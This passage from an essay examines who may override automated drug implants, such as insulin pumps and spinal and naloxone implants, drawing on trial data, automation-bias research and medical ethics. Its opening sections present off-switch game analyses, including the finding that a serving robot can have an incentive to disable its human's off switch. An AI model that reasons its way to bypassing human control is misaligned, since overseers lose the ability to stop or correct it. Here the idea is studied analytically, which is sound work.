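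The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between the value of waiting and the value of its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here π(U) is the chance that the human lets the action go ahead, and E is the average over the robot's uncertainty. Suppose the action has a 99% chance of being worth +1 and a 1% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89 on average. A human who never makes a mistake would block the action only when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.99 and Δ is 0.10. With such a human, waiting is never worse than acting, however confident the robot is.

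If the human blocks half of the bad actions and 2% of the good ones, waiting is worth 0.9202 and Δ is 0.0302. This is the value of the override in the earlier example, because Δ equals e·d·H − (1 − e)·f·h whenever the robot would otherwise act. If the bad action is worth only −1, Δ is −0.0148 and the robot does best by bypassing the human. So even a machine whose only aim is to serve someone can have a reason to disable that person's off switch.

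Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to put an off switch within reach. In general, a robot's incentive to defer to a human grows with its uncertainty about what the human wants and shrinks as the human makes more mistakes. Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use.

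To represent human error, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people mostly go wrong when little is at stake:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

In this formula, e is the usual mathematical constant, and a larger β means the person's decisions are more erratic. Patients may not fit this pattern, because severe hypoglycaemia causes confusion and can impair their judgement most when the decision matters most.

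*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later extended the calculation to other beliefs and other patterns of human error. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that infers what they want can do better than one that always obeys. The proof requires the robot to have a correct model of the person. If the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot obeys less often than it should, and the person may be worse off than if it always obeyed. An insulin algorithm with no information about illness or the menstrual cycle has this kind of gap.

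Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. In their example, a user wants to delete files and knows which of two operating systems the computer runs. The assistant doesn't know which system it is, but it can see which one the deletion code works on. Running the wrong code can crash the computer or do almost nothing. If the assistant always asks first, the best average payoff is 1. The average rises to 1.75 if it runs the less dangerous code without asking and asks only about the other.

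An insulin pump has an exact record of recent insulin doses, while its wearer knows about the run they are about to start, so neither should always control the dose. Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information can make the machine's best policy defer to them less often, so a more detailed display does not necessarily strengthen the case for letting the wearer veto a dose.

Asking also burdens the patient. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, treat the human's preferences as messages to the machine and examine how the burden of sending them changes the best strategy. They also assume that people choose almost at random between options that seem nearly equal. If the pump wakes a patient at 3 a.m. to approve a small change in dose, it disturbs the patient's sleep, and the patient may add little useful judgement.

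### Why a dosing algorithm is a different case

The robot in these games reasons about its user, but a PID controller or a glucose-forecasting algorithm does not. Both have a glucose target but no estimate of what the patient wants, so they have no incentive to protect or disable their off switch. The designer decides whether to do so long before any dose, and the game is more useful as a guide to that decision than as a description of the pump.

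In the game, when the human switches the robot off, the robot also learns that its action was probably bad. An ordinary insulin algorithm makes no such inference. Suppose the sensor reads far too high and the wearer suspends the pump. When they resume, the algorithm receives the same false reading and increases insulin delivery again, so the override has only delayed the error. A better design would treat an unexpected suspension as a sign that the sensor may be wrong and request a finger-prick test.

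The patient also knows less than the human in the original game. A patient may be certain that they want to avoid low blood sugar and still not know whether the next dose will cause it. The game ends after one move, whereas insulin acts for hours, so each override changes what the next dose should be.

### Insulin systems with and without manual corrections

Automated insulin delivery offers the best evidence on what happens when designers take overrides away. According to DiabetesNet, users of the iLet, a worn pump from Beta Bionics, can enter only their body weight and glucose target as settings. They announce a meal as "usual", "more" or "less", and the algorithm sets the dose. They can't change that dose or order a correction when glucose is high.

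*Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022) reports a 13-week trial at 16 US centres with participants aged 6 to 79. It randomly assigned 219 people to the iLet bionic pancreas and 107 to their usual insulin treatment with a glucose sensor. The main outcome was HbA1c, a blood measure of average glucose over roughly three months. It fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% with usual treatment. The iLet group also spent 65% of the time in the target range of 3.9 to 10 mmol/L, compared with 54% in the other group, a difference of 2.6 hours a day after statistical adjustment.

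Low glucose was about equally common in both groups. The median participant spent 0.3% of the time below 3.0 mmol/L with the iLet and 0.2% with usual treatment. Ten people using the iLet had an episode of severe hypoglycaemia, meaning they needed someone else's help, and the comparison group had three episodes. The rates were 17.7 and 10.8 episodes per 100 person-years, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

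People can evidently do well without a manual correction button. The iLet trial doesn't show that removing the button helped them, because the iLet also differed from usual treatment in almost every other respect. About a third of the comparison group injected insulin, and 30% already used a hybrid closed-loop system.

Systems that leave the user more control have achieved similar gains.

| System | Can the user order a correction dose? | Comparison | Extra time in range |
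|---|---|---|---|
| iLet | No | Usual insulin treatment with a sensor | 11 percentage points |
| Control-IQ | Yes | Pump with a sensor | 11 percentage points |
| Cambridge hybrid system | Yes | Pump with a sensor | 10.8 percentage points |

Russell and colleagues cite the Control-IQ result. The Cambridge figure comes from a 12-week trial described in *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes*. The iLet lowered HbA1c by 0.5 points relative to its comparison group, and Control-IQ lowered it by 0.3 points in adults and adolescents. But the participants and comparison treatments differed, so this doesn't settle which approach is better.

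Newer reviews have the same limitation. *Glycaemic control and variability with different commercially available hybrid closed loop systems*, which covers 37 randomised trials published up to April 2025, found that adults' average time in range varied from 63.1% with the Omnipod 5 to 74.4% with the MiniMed 780G. Both systems rely on users to order mealtime doses, so time in range can differ by 11 points without any difference in who orders those doses. *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas* (2025) pooled four iLet trials and found that HbA1c fell by about 0.5 to 0.6 points. All four trials lasted only 13 weeks, which is too short to show whether users become better or worse at spotting the pump's errors.

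In a direct test, all participants would use the same pump, with the correction button locked for a randomly chosen half. To detect a difference in severe hypoglycaemia as large as the one in the iLet trial, researchers would need roughly 470 person-years of use in each group. The iLet trial had about 56 person-years in one group and 28 in the other.

The device in that trial blocked overrides. Two children's glucose stayed high for long periods although the algorithm was already giving the most insulin it could. Doctors in effect overrode the device by prescribing a separate long-acting insulin to use alongside the pump.

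The trial also depended on participants to deal with failures in insulin delivery, because the iLet's algorithm can't distinguish a blocked tube from persistently high glucose. Participants using the iLet had 214 reported episodes of high glucose, nearly all because the tube or needle delivering the insulin had failed. The researchers had given them glucose meters, ketone meters and instructions for handling such failures, and nobody developed ketoacidosis.

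### Extra corrections and invented meals

Users often have a good reason to want more insulin than the algorithm will give. *Safety of User-Initiated Intensification of Insulin Delivery Using Cambridge Hybrid Closed-Loop Algorithm* explains that the dose limits in these systems can leave glucose high during illness, before a period or after a fatty meal. The user then has to add a manual correction, which may be too large.

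Insulin under the skin acts slowly, so glucose can remain high for some time after the algorithm has given the right dose, and the high reading can make that dose look wrong. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* warns that a manual correction on top of that insulin is likely to cause hypoglycaemia. It advises users to check first how much insulin the system has delivered.

Users can intervene more often without having more lows. *Bolusing frequency and amount impacts glucose control during hybrid closed‐loop* found that users who gave themselves boluses more often spent more time in range and no more time below it. But the study analyzed existing records, and many of those boluses were for meals. People who remember every mealtime dose probably also manage the rest of their diabetes more carefully.

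One compromise is to let users tell the algorithm to give more or less insulin without choosing the dose. CamAPS FX, the phone app that runs the Cambridge algorithm, has a "Boost" button that makes the algorithm act as if the person needed about 35% more insulin. The algorithm still responds to glucose, so it can cut back if the level falls. An "Ease-off" button raises the glucose target and reduces insulin. Royston, Bergford and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of options to ″Boost″ (enhancing insulin infusion rates) and ″Ease-off″*, examined a year of data from 7,464 users. The typical user used Boost about four times a week, for 65 minutes at a time, and Ease-off about twice a week.

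The median user spent no time below 3.9 mmol/L while Boost was on, compared with 2.1% of the time when neither feature was on. This is less reassuring than it looks because glucose averaged 12.7 mmol/L when users pressed Boost, so it had a long way to fall, and the Boost figure excludes lows that came after they turned it off. With Ease-off on, the median user spent 7.0% of the time below 3.9 mmol/L, probably because people used it when they expected glucose to drop. Royston and colleagues could not tell what would have happened without either button. They found one severe low with Boost on, in someone who had just given too large a manual correction.

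When a system has no button for extra insulin, some users enter carbohydrates they haven't eaten so that the algorithm delivers more. *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle* quotes a woman with a patient-built system who did this after changing her settings failed to control her glucose. James, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas Implantables*, warn that such entries can destabilise glucose and make lows more likely. DiabetesNet also advises against the practice.

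*Does minimed 780GTM insulin pump system affect energy and nutrient intake?* suggests that the habit may be common. Before participants switched to automatic mode, the carbohydrates they announced to the pump were consistent with their food diaries. Six months later they announced an average of 230 g a day, 25% more than the 184 g they recorded in their diaries. People do leave food out of diaries, but that alone wouldn't explain why the gap appeared only after the switch. Median time in range rose from 79% to 81%, so there is no sign that the extra entries harmed the group as a whole.

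Reporting a fake meal to get insulin is worse than requesting the insulin directly, even if the dose is the same. The fake meal goes into the record that the clinician later reviews, and an adaptive algorithm may learn from it. If designers remove a control because people misuse it, some of those people will probably find a substitute that is harder to detect.

Many wrong entries are honest mistakes. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* cites research in which people overestimated 49% of small meals and underestimated 64% of large ones. The algorithm can partly correct such errors. *Impact of erroneous meal insulin bolus with dual-hormone artificial pancreas* compared correct and exaggerated meal estimates in a randomised trial of a system that delivers both insulin and glucagon. For a 45 g meal, the exaggerated estimate raised the median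 bolus from 4.8 to 8.4 units. The system then cut background insulin from 5.7 to 4.3 units, mostly two to three hours after the meal, which offset about 1.4 of the 3.6 extra units. That reduction was not quite statistically significant. Compensation of this kind makes h smaller, so overrides are safer to allow.

Automatic compensation can be dangerous when someone eats sugar to treat low blood glucose and the algorithm responds to the rise by delivering more insulin. Springer Medicine describes a trial in which this led to two episodes of severe hypoglycaemia among people using automated delivery, while those using an ordinary pump had none. The users had acted sensibly but had no way to enter the reason their glucose was rising. A button marked "treating a low" could block automatic corrections for a short time.

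### Leaving automatic mode

Turning off the algorithm is a much bigger override than adding a dose, because the person loses all its later decisions, including the good ones. Close Concerns' *Diabetes Care publishes study assessing glycemic outcomes with Control-IQ and Omnipod 5* summarises research on 202 young people who rarely gave themselves mealtime insulin. Those with Control-IQ had their glucose in range 55% of the time, compared with 47% for those with the Omnipod 5. Close Concerns attributes the difference to Control-IQ users spending more time in automatic mode and receiving automatic boluses. The study wasn't randomised, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

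*Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a crossover trial in 26 adults on dialysis, whose blood sugar was in range 52.8% of the time with a fully automatic system and 37.7% with conventional treatment. The only severe episode of low blood sugar in the automatic period occurred while the algorithm was not running. A single event proves little, but manual control also leads to errors. In hospitals, some automatic controllers of blood-pressure drugs kept hypotension below 2%, while Felippe and colleagues report 12–26% when staff adjusted the drug by hand.

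A fair value for H therefore depends on what the person does after taking over. If they switch off a faulty algorithm and then dose badly for two days, the override may have been right for the first hour and harmful after that. Pumps could reduce this risk by offering to resume automatic control once the sensor reading matches a finger-prick test.

### Removing the meal announcement

Trials that remove or simplify the meal announcement are useful here because some of them change the user's role while keeping the same device.

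In adolescents using the MiniMed 780G, time in range averaged 80.3% when they counted carbohydrates and 73.5% when they chose one of three preset meal sizes, according to *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*. Counting added nearly seven percentage points, or more than an hour and a half in range per day, despite the errors people make when they count.

A smaller study found less difference. *Fully closed-loop systems*, a 2026 article, describes 16 adolescents at a residential camp who used a locked version of an open-source algorithm for three days in each of three modes. Average time in range was between 79.9% and 83.3% whether they counted carbohydrates, gave a rough meal size or announced nothing. Very low glucose was slightly more common when they counted carbohydrates. With so few people and days, the study could have missed a difference large enough to matter.

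In two studies, the algorithms coped with a small unannounced meal, but a larger one left glucose high for hours. In *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro* (2025), 18 adults using CamAPS FX ate a standard meal with no bolus. Over the eight-hour session, their glucose was in range 39.9% of the time with standard rapid-acting insulin and 49.3% with a faster version, a difference that could have been due to chance. Low glucose was rare with both. *The CRUMB study* (2026) gave 20 young people small breakfasts containing 30 g of carbohydrate. Four hours later, the change in glucose did not differ significantly between announced and unannounced meals.

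*On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (2026), a systematic review, also finds mixed results. Algorithms that detect meals automatically clearly outperform treatment without automation. Some also do better than hybrid systems in which the user announces meals, but others do the same or worse. A false detection can cause low blood sugar if the algorithm doesn't account for insulin already in the body.

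The delay matters less for an implant that delivers insulin into the peritoneal space, where it acts sooner. Even so, the results support keeping a way for users to tell the device about things it can't sense. Telling the algorithm about a meal or a run is also safer than choosing a dose, because the algorithm can still account for the insulin already active.

### How automation changes the person

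In the model, d and f are fixed, but long use of a device can change both. Gaube and colleagues note that overseers miss errors and introduce new ones. Four effects are especially relevant, and the clearest measurements of them come from outside insulin treatment.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other evidence suggests it is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of the images when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. If patients behave like the inexperienced radiologists, a display that shows high confidence could lower d well below the 50% in the example.

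Complacency means checking less because the machine has been reliable. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers run a flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers caught 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when its reliability was constant. With e at 1% and f at 2%, that fall in d would raise the break-even value of H/h from 2.4 to 6. Months of reliable operation therefore make people less likely to notice when a device fails.

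A takeover helps less if the person has lost the skill to dose by hand, even if they notice the fault. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed. Someone with diabetes who hasn't calculated a dose for years may similarly struggle to do so when the pump fails.

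Alarm fatigue is the slower or weaker response that follows too many useless alarms. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital for *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*. About 87% of the alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward required no action. The more of these a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer they took to respond to the next alarm. A patient at home who responds slowly has no colleague to answer the alarm instead.

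Designers have tried to reduce each effect, with uneven evidence of success. To counter complacency, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) handed the engine-monitoring task back to volunteers for ten minutes in the middle of a session. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, they report that these volunteers then detected more failures than people whose system had stayed automatic throughout. An insulin user might do something similar by occasionally working out a dose before seeing the algorithm's answer. This would also exercise the skill they need in a takeover, with less risk than turning the algorithm off.

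Working out an answer first may also help against automation bias. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for example by having them decide first or wait for the advice. People followed wrong suggestions less often than they did with ordinary explanations, but they gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. Felippe and colleagues point out that requiring confirmation at the bedside can bring back the delays and workload that automation was supposed to remove. A confirmation step suits a large manual bolus, where a delay of a few seconds does little harm, but it would be a mistake on a control that stops insulin when blood sugar is low.

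The most direct remedy for alarm fatigue is to remove alarms that need no response. Graham and Cvach (2010), in *Monitor Alarm Fatigue*, describe a hospital unit that adjusted its default alarm limits and trained nurses to set alarms for each patient. Critical monitor alarms fell by 43%. That figure doesn't show whether patients' health improved, and a limit set too loosely could keep an important alarm from sounding.

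None of these experiments involved people living with a drug implant. Felippe and colleagues found that even bedside studies usually describe the burden of overrides and the time staff take to assume control without measuring either. They want every trial to report how often people overrode the device, why, and how long it took. For implants, researchers should also record how glucose, breathing or muscle tone changed after each override and after each alarm that the patient ignored. They could then estimate d and f from data instead of guessing.

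## Who may override: patient, clinician or someone else

Override authority is the recognised right to change or stop a device's dosing. It is separate from having a working control, and a person may have one without the other. A patient may have this right even when using it may be bad for their health. For example, they may want a spinal morphine pump turned off because the drug dulls their thinking, knowing that the pain will return.

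The main argument for giving patients this authority starts from refusal:

1. A patient who is able to decide may refuse a treatment that is already under way.
2. Automatic dosing is a treatment that is already under way.
3. The patient may therefore have the dosing stopped.

Doctors and ethicists have debated this reasoning at length in the case of two cardiac implants. A pacemaker stimulates a heart that beats too slowly, and an implantable defibrillator shocks the heart out of a dangerous rhythm. Neither dispenses a drug, but both act automatically, and a patient may die after someone turns one off.

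### Refusing a treatment that has already begun

Under US law, a patient with decision-making capacity may refuse any treatment or have it withdrawn, whether or not they are dying, according to the *HRS Expert Consensus Statement on the Management of Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices* by Lampert, Hayes and colleagues. The Heart Rhythm Society (HRS) published the statement in 2010 and reaffirmed it in March 2023.

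The legal support for a patient's right to override an implant comes from rulings about other machines. In 1976 the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that Karen Quinlan had a right to refuse a ventilator, although her doctors believed she would die without it. In 1990 the US Supreme Court confirmed the right to refuse life-sustaining treatment in a case about a feeding tube. The US Supreme Court had not ruled on a cardiac implant when Lampert and colleagues wrote, but they argue that the right belongs to the patient and doesn't depend on the type of machine. They also see no legal or ethical difference between declining an implant and having it turned off years later. A clinician who continues a treatment after a valid refusal commits battery, even with good intentions.

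Some clinicians object that turning off a life-sustaining device is killing. In a survey that Lampert and colleagues cite, about 10% of respondents regarded deactivating a pacemaker on which the patient depended as assisted suicide or euthanasia. Lampert and colleagues answer that the clinician intends only to end an unwanted treatment, and that the patient then dies of the underlying disease.

This answer works less well for spinal baclofen. A patient whose pacemaker stops may die of the heart condition they already had, but one whose baclofen stops suddenly may die of withdrawal, a risk created by the treatment. Spasticity alone would not have killed them. The patient can still refuse the drug, but the clinician should normally honour the refusal by lowering the dose in steps.

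A patient who understands the danger and also refuses a gradual reduction is a harder case. Lampert and colleagues say that patients can't compel a clinician to violate reasonable medical practice, so the clinician could refuse to stop the pump suddenly at home. But each reduced dose would also be a treatment the patient has refused, and if the clinician does nothing, the pump will continue at the full rate. The least bad course is probably to stop the pump in hospital, with treatment for withdrawal ready if the patient will accept it.

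The right to refuse is also less settled outside the United States. Lampert and colleagues noted in 2010 that some European countries prohibited doctors from deactivating a pacemaker in a patient who depended on it. Portig, Hofacker and colleagues point out in *Cardiologists' perspective on termination of pacemaker therapy* (2024) that the relevant European consensus statement mentions the right to refuse a pacemaker but gives further guidance only on defibrillators.

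### Treatment or part of the patient

Someone could accept the right to refuse treatment but deny that an implant counts as treatment. A transplanted heart was once a treatment too, but few people think a doctor may stop it on request. In *Within You / Without You*, Sulmasy (2007) asks when a device becomes part of the patient, so that stopping it resembles killing more than withdrawing care.

An implant's location inside the body isn't enough reason to refuse a patient's request to remove it. Sulmasy gives the example of a drug implant that releases a hormone-blocking medicine for prostate cancer. If it causes hot flushes and pain, he says, the doctor should remove it when the patient asks. Yet most surgeons would refuse to remove a skin graft, which is on the outside of the body, from a burn patient who would then die of infection. How long the patient has had a treatment doesn't settle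 the matter either, since a person may refuse a ventilator after 30 years on it.

Sulmasy instead classifies therapies by what they do. In his view, a defibrillator helps return the body to its normal state and so never becomes part of the patient. By the same reasoning, neither would a naloxone implant. Insulin is different because it takes over a function that the body has lost. For therapies of this kind, Sulmasy distinguishes those that substitute for the function from those that fully replace it, as a successful organ transplant does. He counts insulin injections as a substitute, so a dying patient may stop them. Transplanted insulin-making cells are a replacement, and he thinks that injecting a poison to destroy them would be morally the same as destroying a healthy person's own cells.

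He lists several signs of a replacement. The table applies four of them to treatments that deliver a drug or hormone.

| Sign of a replacement | Programmed spinal pump | Closed-loop insulin implant | Transplanted islet cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to changes in the body | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can grow or repair itself | No | No | To some extent |
| Needs no outside energy or supplies | No | No | Yes |
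| Needs no control by an expert | No | Partly | Yes |

Better algorithms will make insulin implants look more like the replacements in the first row, but the devices will still need refills. Each refill is a new medical act that requires consent. A patient can therefore end the treatment by declining the next refill, without anyone reprogramming the pump, though stopping baclofen this way would be dangerous.

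A sealed islet chamber such as βAir is harder to classify, because it responds to glucose but needs regular oxygen. Removing it seems closer to ending a treatment, since a surgeon could take it out without destroying any of the patient's own organs, and the patient would return to the diabetes they had before. Sulmasy calls his distinction provisional, and it matters mainly to people who oppose euthanasia and less to those who think the patient's wishes are decisive.

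### A right to have it stopped and a button to stop it

For most drug implants, then, the argument succeeds. It entitles patients to have other people end the treatment, but not to have a control that lets them stop it immediately themselves.

For cardiac implants, Lampert and colleagues require an order from the responsible physician, who must confirm that the patient has capacity, discuss the consequences and specify which functions to turn off. In an emergency the order can be verbal, with written documentation within 24 hours. A specialist then reprograms the device. Lampert and colleagues write that patients "do not have the right to demand mistreatment", so a patient can't insist on surgery to remove the device when reprogramming has the same effect without the risk of infection.

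These checks take time, and the implant keeps working meanwhile. A doctor who disagrees with the refusal could thwart it by delaying, so a clinic needs a deadline for acting on a refusal as well as a procedure. Patients should also know before the operation who can stop the device and how long that takes. *AMA Code of Medical Ethics' Opinions Related to Implantable Devices* (Dinallo, 2021) describes a general duty to explain a monitoring device's limitations and risks, and the lack of a stop control is a limitation.

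An immediate control has to be justified by the harm a delay would do. About 20% of people with defibrillators receive painful shocks in their last weeks of life. Lampert and colleagues therefore suggest giving terminally ill patients a ring-shaped magnet with instructions. The magnet usually suspends the shocks while it is held over the device, without stopping the pacemaker function.

The magnet is a good model because it temporarily stops only the function that is causing harm. A pause button on an insulin pump has similar advantages. For baclofen, the equivalent might be a control that lets the patient lower the dose at once, but not below a minimum that a clinician has set. Stopping the drug completely would still require a clinician.

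### How patients and clinicians share control of spinal pumps

Clinicians hold nearly all the authority over today's spinal pumps. Fixed-rate models, such as Codman's 3000, offer no extra doses, according to *Intrathecal Drug Delivery (ITDD) systems for cancer pain*. Patients with a SynchroMed II can request a bolus with a handset, but the clinician sets how many they may have in 24 hours, and a lockout blocks further requests. Clinicians can also set up alerts for patients who exceed their limits, according to HCPLive's *FDA Approves SynchroMed for Patient-Directed Chronic Pain Management*. Medtronic rules out using the handset to give opioids to people who are not already used to them.

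Patients' right to refuse treatment entitles them to less of a drug, but the handset lets them have more, and they still need a clinician to reduce the background dose. The handset is justified instead by the fact that pain can flare up within minutes and only the patient feels it.

Brogan, Winter and Okifuji (2015), in *Prospective Observational Study of Patient-Controlled Intrathecal Analgesia*, studied people with severe cancer pain who could trigger extra doses (boluses) from their implanted pumps. They enrolled 98 patients and analysed 58. The boluses relieved 65% of a pain flare on average, compared with 47% for the patients' previous medicines, and typically began to work in 10 minutes instead of 30. About 61% of patients rated the boluses "a lot better".

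ONS, the US Oncology Nursing Society, reports that each bolus usually started at 10% of the daily dose, with one available every two to four hours. A patient who took every permitted bolus would therefore receive

extra drug per day = (24 ÷ hours between boluses) × 10% of the daily dose

How well a lockout protects the patient depends on the interval the clinician chooses. A patient who takes every permitted bolus would add 60% to the daily dose at four-hour intervals and 120% at two-hour intervals, unless the clinician also caps the number of boluses per day.

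Among the 98 pumps, ONS lists one infection that required removal, three cases of headache from leaking spinal fluid, and no overdoses. Even if there were none, the true overdose rate could be as high as about 3% over the follow-up of only 12 to 82 days. The study also had no group with the same pump but no handset, so it can't show whether the handset added risk.

Bedside pumps that let patients give themselves opioids through a vein have a longer record. *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* cites a meta-analysis in which side effects were about as common as with other ways of giving opioids, except that itching was more common. This is reassuring about patients' judgement, but nurses were nearby. Some bedside pumps can also override the patient. *A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia*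 describes one that pauses when the patient's oxygen level or pulse crosses a safety threshold, then lengthens the lockout when it restarts. Current spinal pumps have no sensor for these vital signs.

Leaving control with clinicians doesn't remove human error. *Fifteen years of intrathecal baclofen therapy in China* (2026) documents 24 complications in 19 people, about one for every nine years of pump use. Human error stopped the pump in two cases, and patients missed refill appointments in two others.

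An experimental implant gives the user complete control. *Implantable device actuated by manual button clicks for noninvasive self‐drug administration* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2022) describes a finger-sized device with a button that the user presses through the skin. It worked in rats, where one click delivered one unit of insulin. Each click releases about 10 microlitres, and the test reservoir held 920, enough for roughly 90 clicks. A stiff spring guards against accidental presses, but the device has no electronics that could enforce a lockout, so nothing prevents a confused user, or someone else who can find the button, from giving repeated doses.

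### When people disagree

Resolving most conflicts depends on whether the patient has capacity, which Lampert and colleagues describe as the ability to understand the relevant information, appreciate the consequences, reason about the options and communicate a choice that fits one's values. A clinician should require more evidence of capacity when the consequences are more serious, but a patient's disagreement with the doctor isn't evidence of incapacity.

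A person with a naloxone implant might ask a clinic to disable it so that they can use opioids without risking sudden withdrawal. Patients don't need a good reason to refuse treatment, though many clinicians would find this request hard to accept. Addiction alone doesn't prove that someone lacks the capacity to decide, but intoxication or severe withdrawal may temporarily impair it. If the person is intoxicated, the clinic should leave the implant on and assess them again when they are sober. If they have capacity, the clinic should disable it.

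Turning off the whole device may be unnecessary. Clinicians can already turn off a defibrillator's shocks while leaving its pacemaker running. Similarly, a clinic could turn off the automatic naloxone and keep the overdose alarm, if the patient agreed. The patient would lose the protection that works when they are alone, but a friend might still hear the alarm in time to help.

A delirious patient who tears at their abdomen and demands that staff stop the pump probably can't validly refuse treatment. The decision then passes to a proxy, either someone the patient named in advance or someone the law identifies. The proxy should choose what the patient would have wanted. Lampert and colleagues suggest asking what the patient would say if they could wake for 15 minutes and understand everything, but then had to return to their present condition.

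Staff shouldn't dismiss a confused patient's demand while they look for the proxy, because the confusion may itself be a sign of a wrong dose. *Troubleshooting intrathecal pumps in pain management* (2026) advises clinicians to examine the patient, check the pump's settings and logs, and consider reducing or stopping the infusion if they suspect the patient is getting too much drug. They can take these safety steps without deciding whether the patient has validly refused. A short pause while staff look for the proxy is reasonable for insulin but usually not for baclofen.

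A 13-year-old might want less spinal baclofen because it leaves her legs too weak to stand, while her father wants to keep the dose because it makes her easier to dress and lift. If she lacks capacity, her parents decide, but they must decide in her interests, which Lampert and colleagues warn can conflict with the parents' own needs. The researchers add that children can reason about medical choices from about age 12, and that experience of a long illness helps. But children under 14 or 15 rarely oppose authority, so her doctors could have learned little from her agreement, and her open disagreement deserves attention. A small trial reduction, which the clinician could reverse, would let everyone see the effect. Lampert and colleagues were writing mainly about dying children, so their advice fits this case only loosely.

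When a clinician wants dosing to continue and a competent patient refuses, the patient's decision prevails. A clinician with a moral objection may decline to turn the device off personally but must involve a colleague who will. This duty needs enforcing with drug implants because treatment continues if the objecting clinician does nothing.

The device's manufacturer can also be an obstacle. Survey data in Lampert and colleagues' statement suggest that company representatives carried out half of all deactivations of cardiac implants. These representatives may also decline to deactivate a device, and their companies have their own policies. A patient with a clear right to stop a device could therefore still depend on its manufacturer to do so.

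Legal pressure raises doubts about the original consent. A judge might offer someone a naloxone implant as a condition of avoiding prison. The person may sincerely prefer the implant, but accepting it to avoid prison is weak evidence that they want it. If they later refuse it, the clinician should treat the refusal like any other and leave the legal consequences to the court, unless the court can lawfully order the treatment itself. A patient may also be pressured to have the device turned off, for instance by a partner, so the clinician should speak to the patient alone.

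A record of overdoses would make the legal position worse. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Medical implants* (2019) describes a US case in which prosecutors used data from a man's pacemaker to help convict him of fraud. A probation officer could similarly use a naloxone implant's log to see every suspected relapse. Someone on probation might want the implant turned off even if they were glad of the protection.

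### Agreements that bind a later self

A conventional advance directive takes effect when a patient can no longer make decisions. It can name a proxy, list the patient's wishes, or both. All 50 US states recognise such documents, yet Lampert and colleagues report that very few people with cardiac implants mention the device in theirs. For a patient with a drug implant, a vague instruction such as "Stop all treatment" could cause baclofen withdrawal at the end of life, when the patient had only wanted to be comfortable. A better directive would name the pump and specify whether to continue, reduce or stop each drug.

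In a self-binding agreement, a patient asks a clinic in advance to refuse their later requests to override the implant. This is often called a Ulysses contract, after the sailor who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his orders while he listened to the Sirens. For example, a person in recovery might ask a clinic to keep their naloxone implant on for six months, even if they later demand to have it turned off.

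The case for such agreements is that people can foresee their own bad decisions. Someone who has relapsed before knows how they will think during a craving. If a single request can disable the implant, it may be off when they need it. Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability*, say that autonomous actions should ideally agree with a person's long-term character and moral values. On that view, keeping to the agreement could respect the person more than granting a later request to turn off the implant.

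A person who signed an agreement limiting their own ability to override the implant may later have a good reason to override it. The implant may have caused repeated false alarms, or the person may have broken a leg and need strong opioids for a few weeks. An outsider can't easily distinguish a craving from a change of mind. The agreement also conflicts with people's right to refuse a treatment they once accepted. And if a court or family pressed the person to sign, enforcing the agreement would prolong that pressure.

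A short delay might provide much of the benefit. The patient could agree in advance that, after a request to disable the implant, the clinic will wait 24 hours, check the patient's decision-making capacity, and disable the implant if the patient repeats the request. A naloxone implant gives no drug unless it detects an overdose, so the wait would impose less on the patient than another day of an unwanted infusion.

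The delay doesn't remove the conflict entirely. If a patient had capacity when they made the request and overdoses 12 hours later, the implant will treat them against their most recent valid wish. A clinic can defend a delay it needs to assess capacity, but holding a clearly competent person to a six-month promise would need legal authority that an ordinary advance directive doesn't provide.

### Responsibility without control

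Clinicians are sometimes responsible for a patient's safety but have little power over the device. James and colleagues examine this problem in people who build their own automated insulin systems from a commercial sensor and pump and free software such as Loop or OpenAPS.

A company that sells an insulin system must document its software, control updates and investigate incidents. With a self-built system, nobody has to do this, and the user in effect becomes the manufacturer. The doctor can't readily check which version is running or how the user has altered it. James and colleagues call the doctor's position "responsibility without control". Doctors who refuse to be involved may leave a patient at risk, but those who help may appear to endorse an unapproved device. The law gives little guidance on whether advising on such a system counts as prescribing it.

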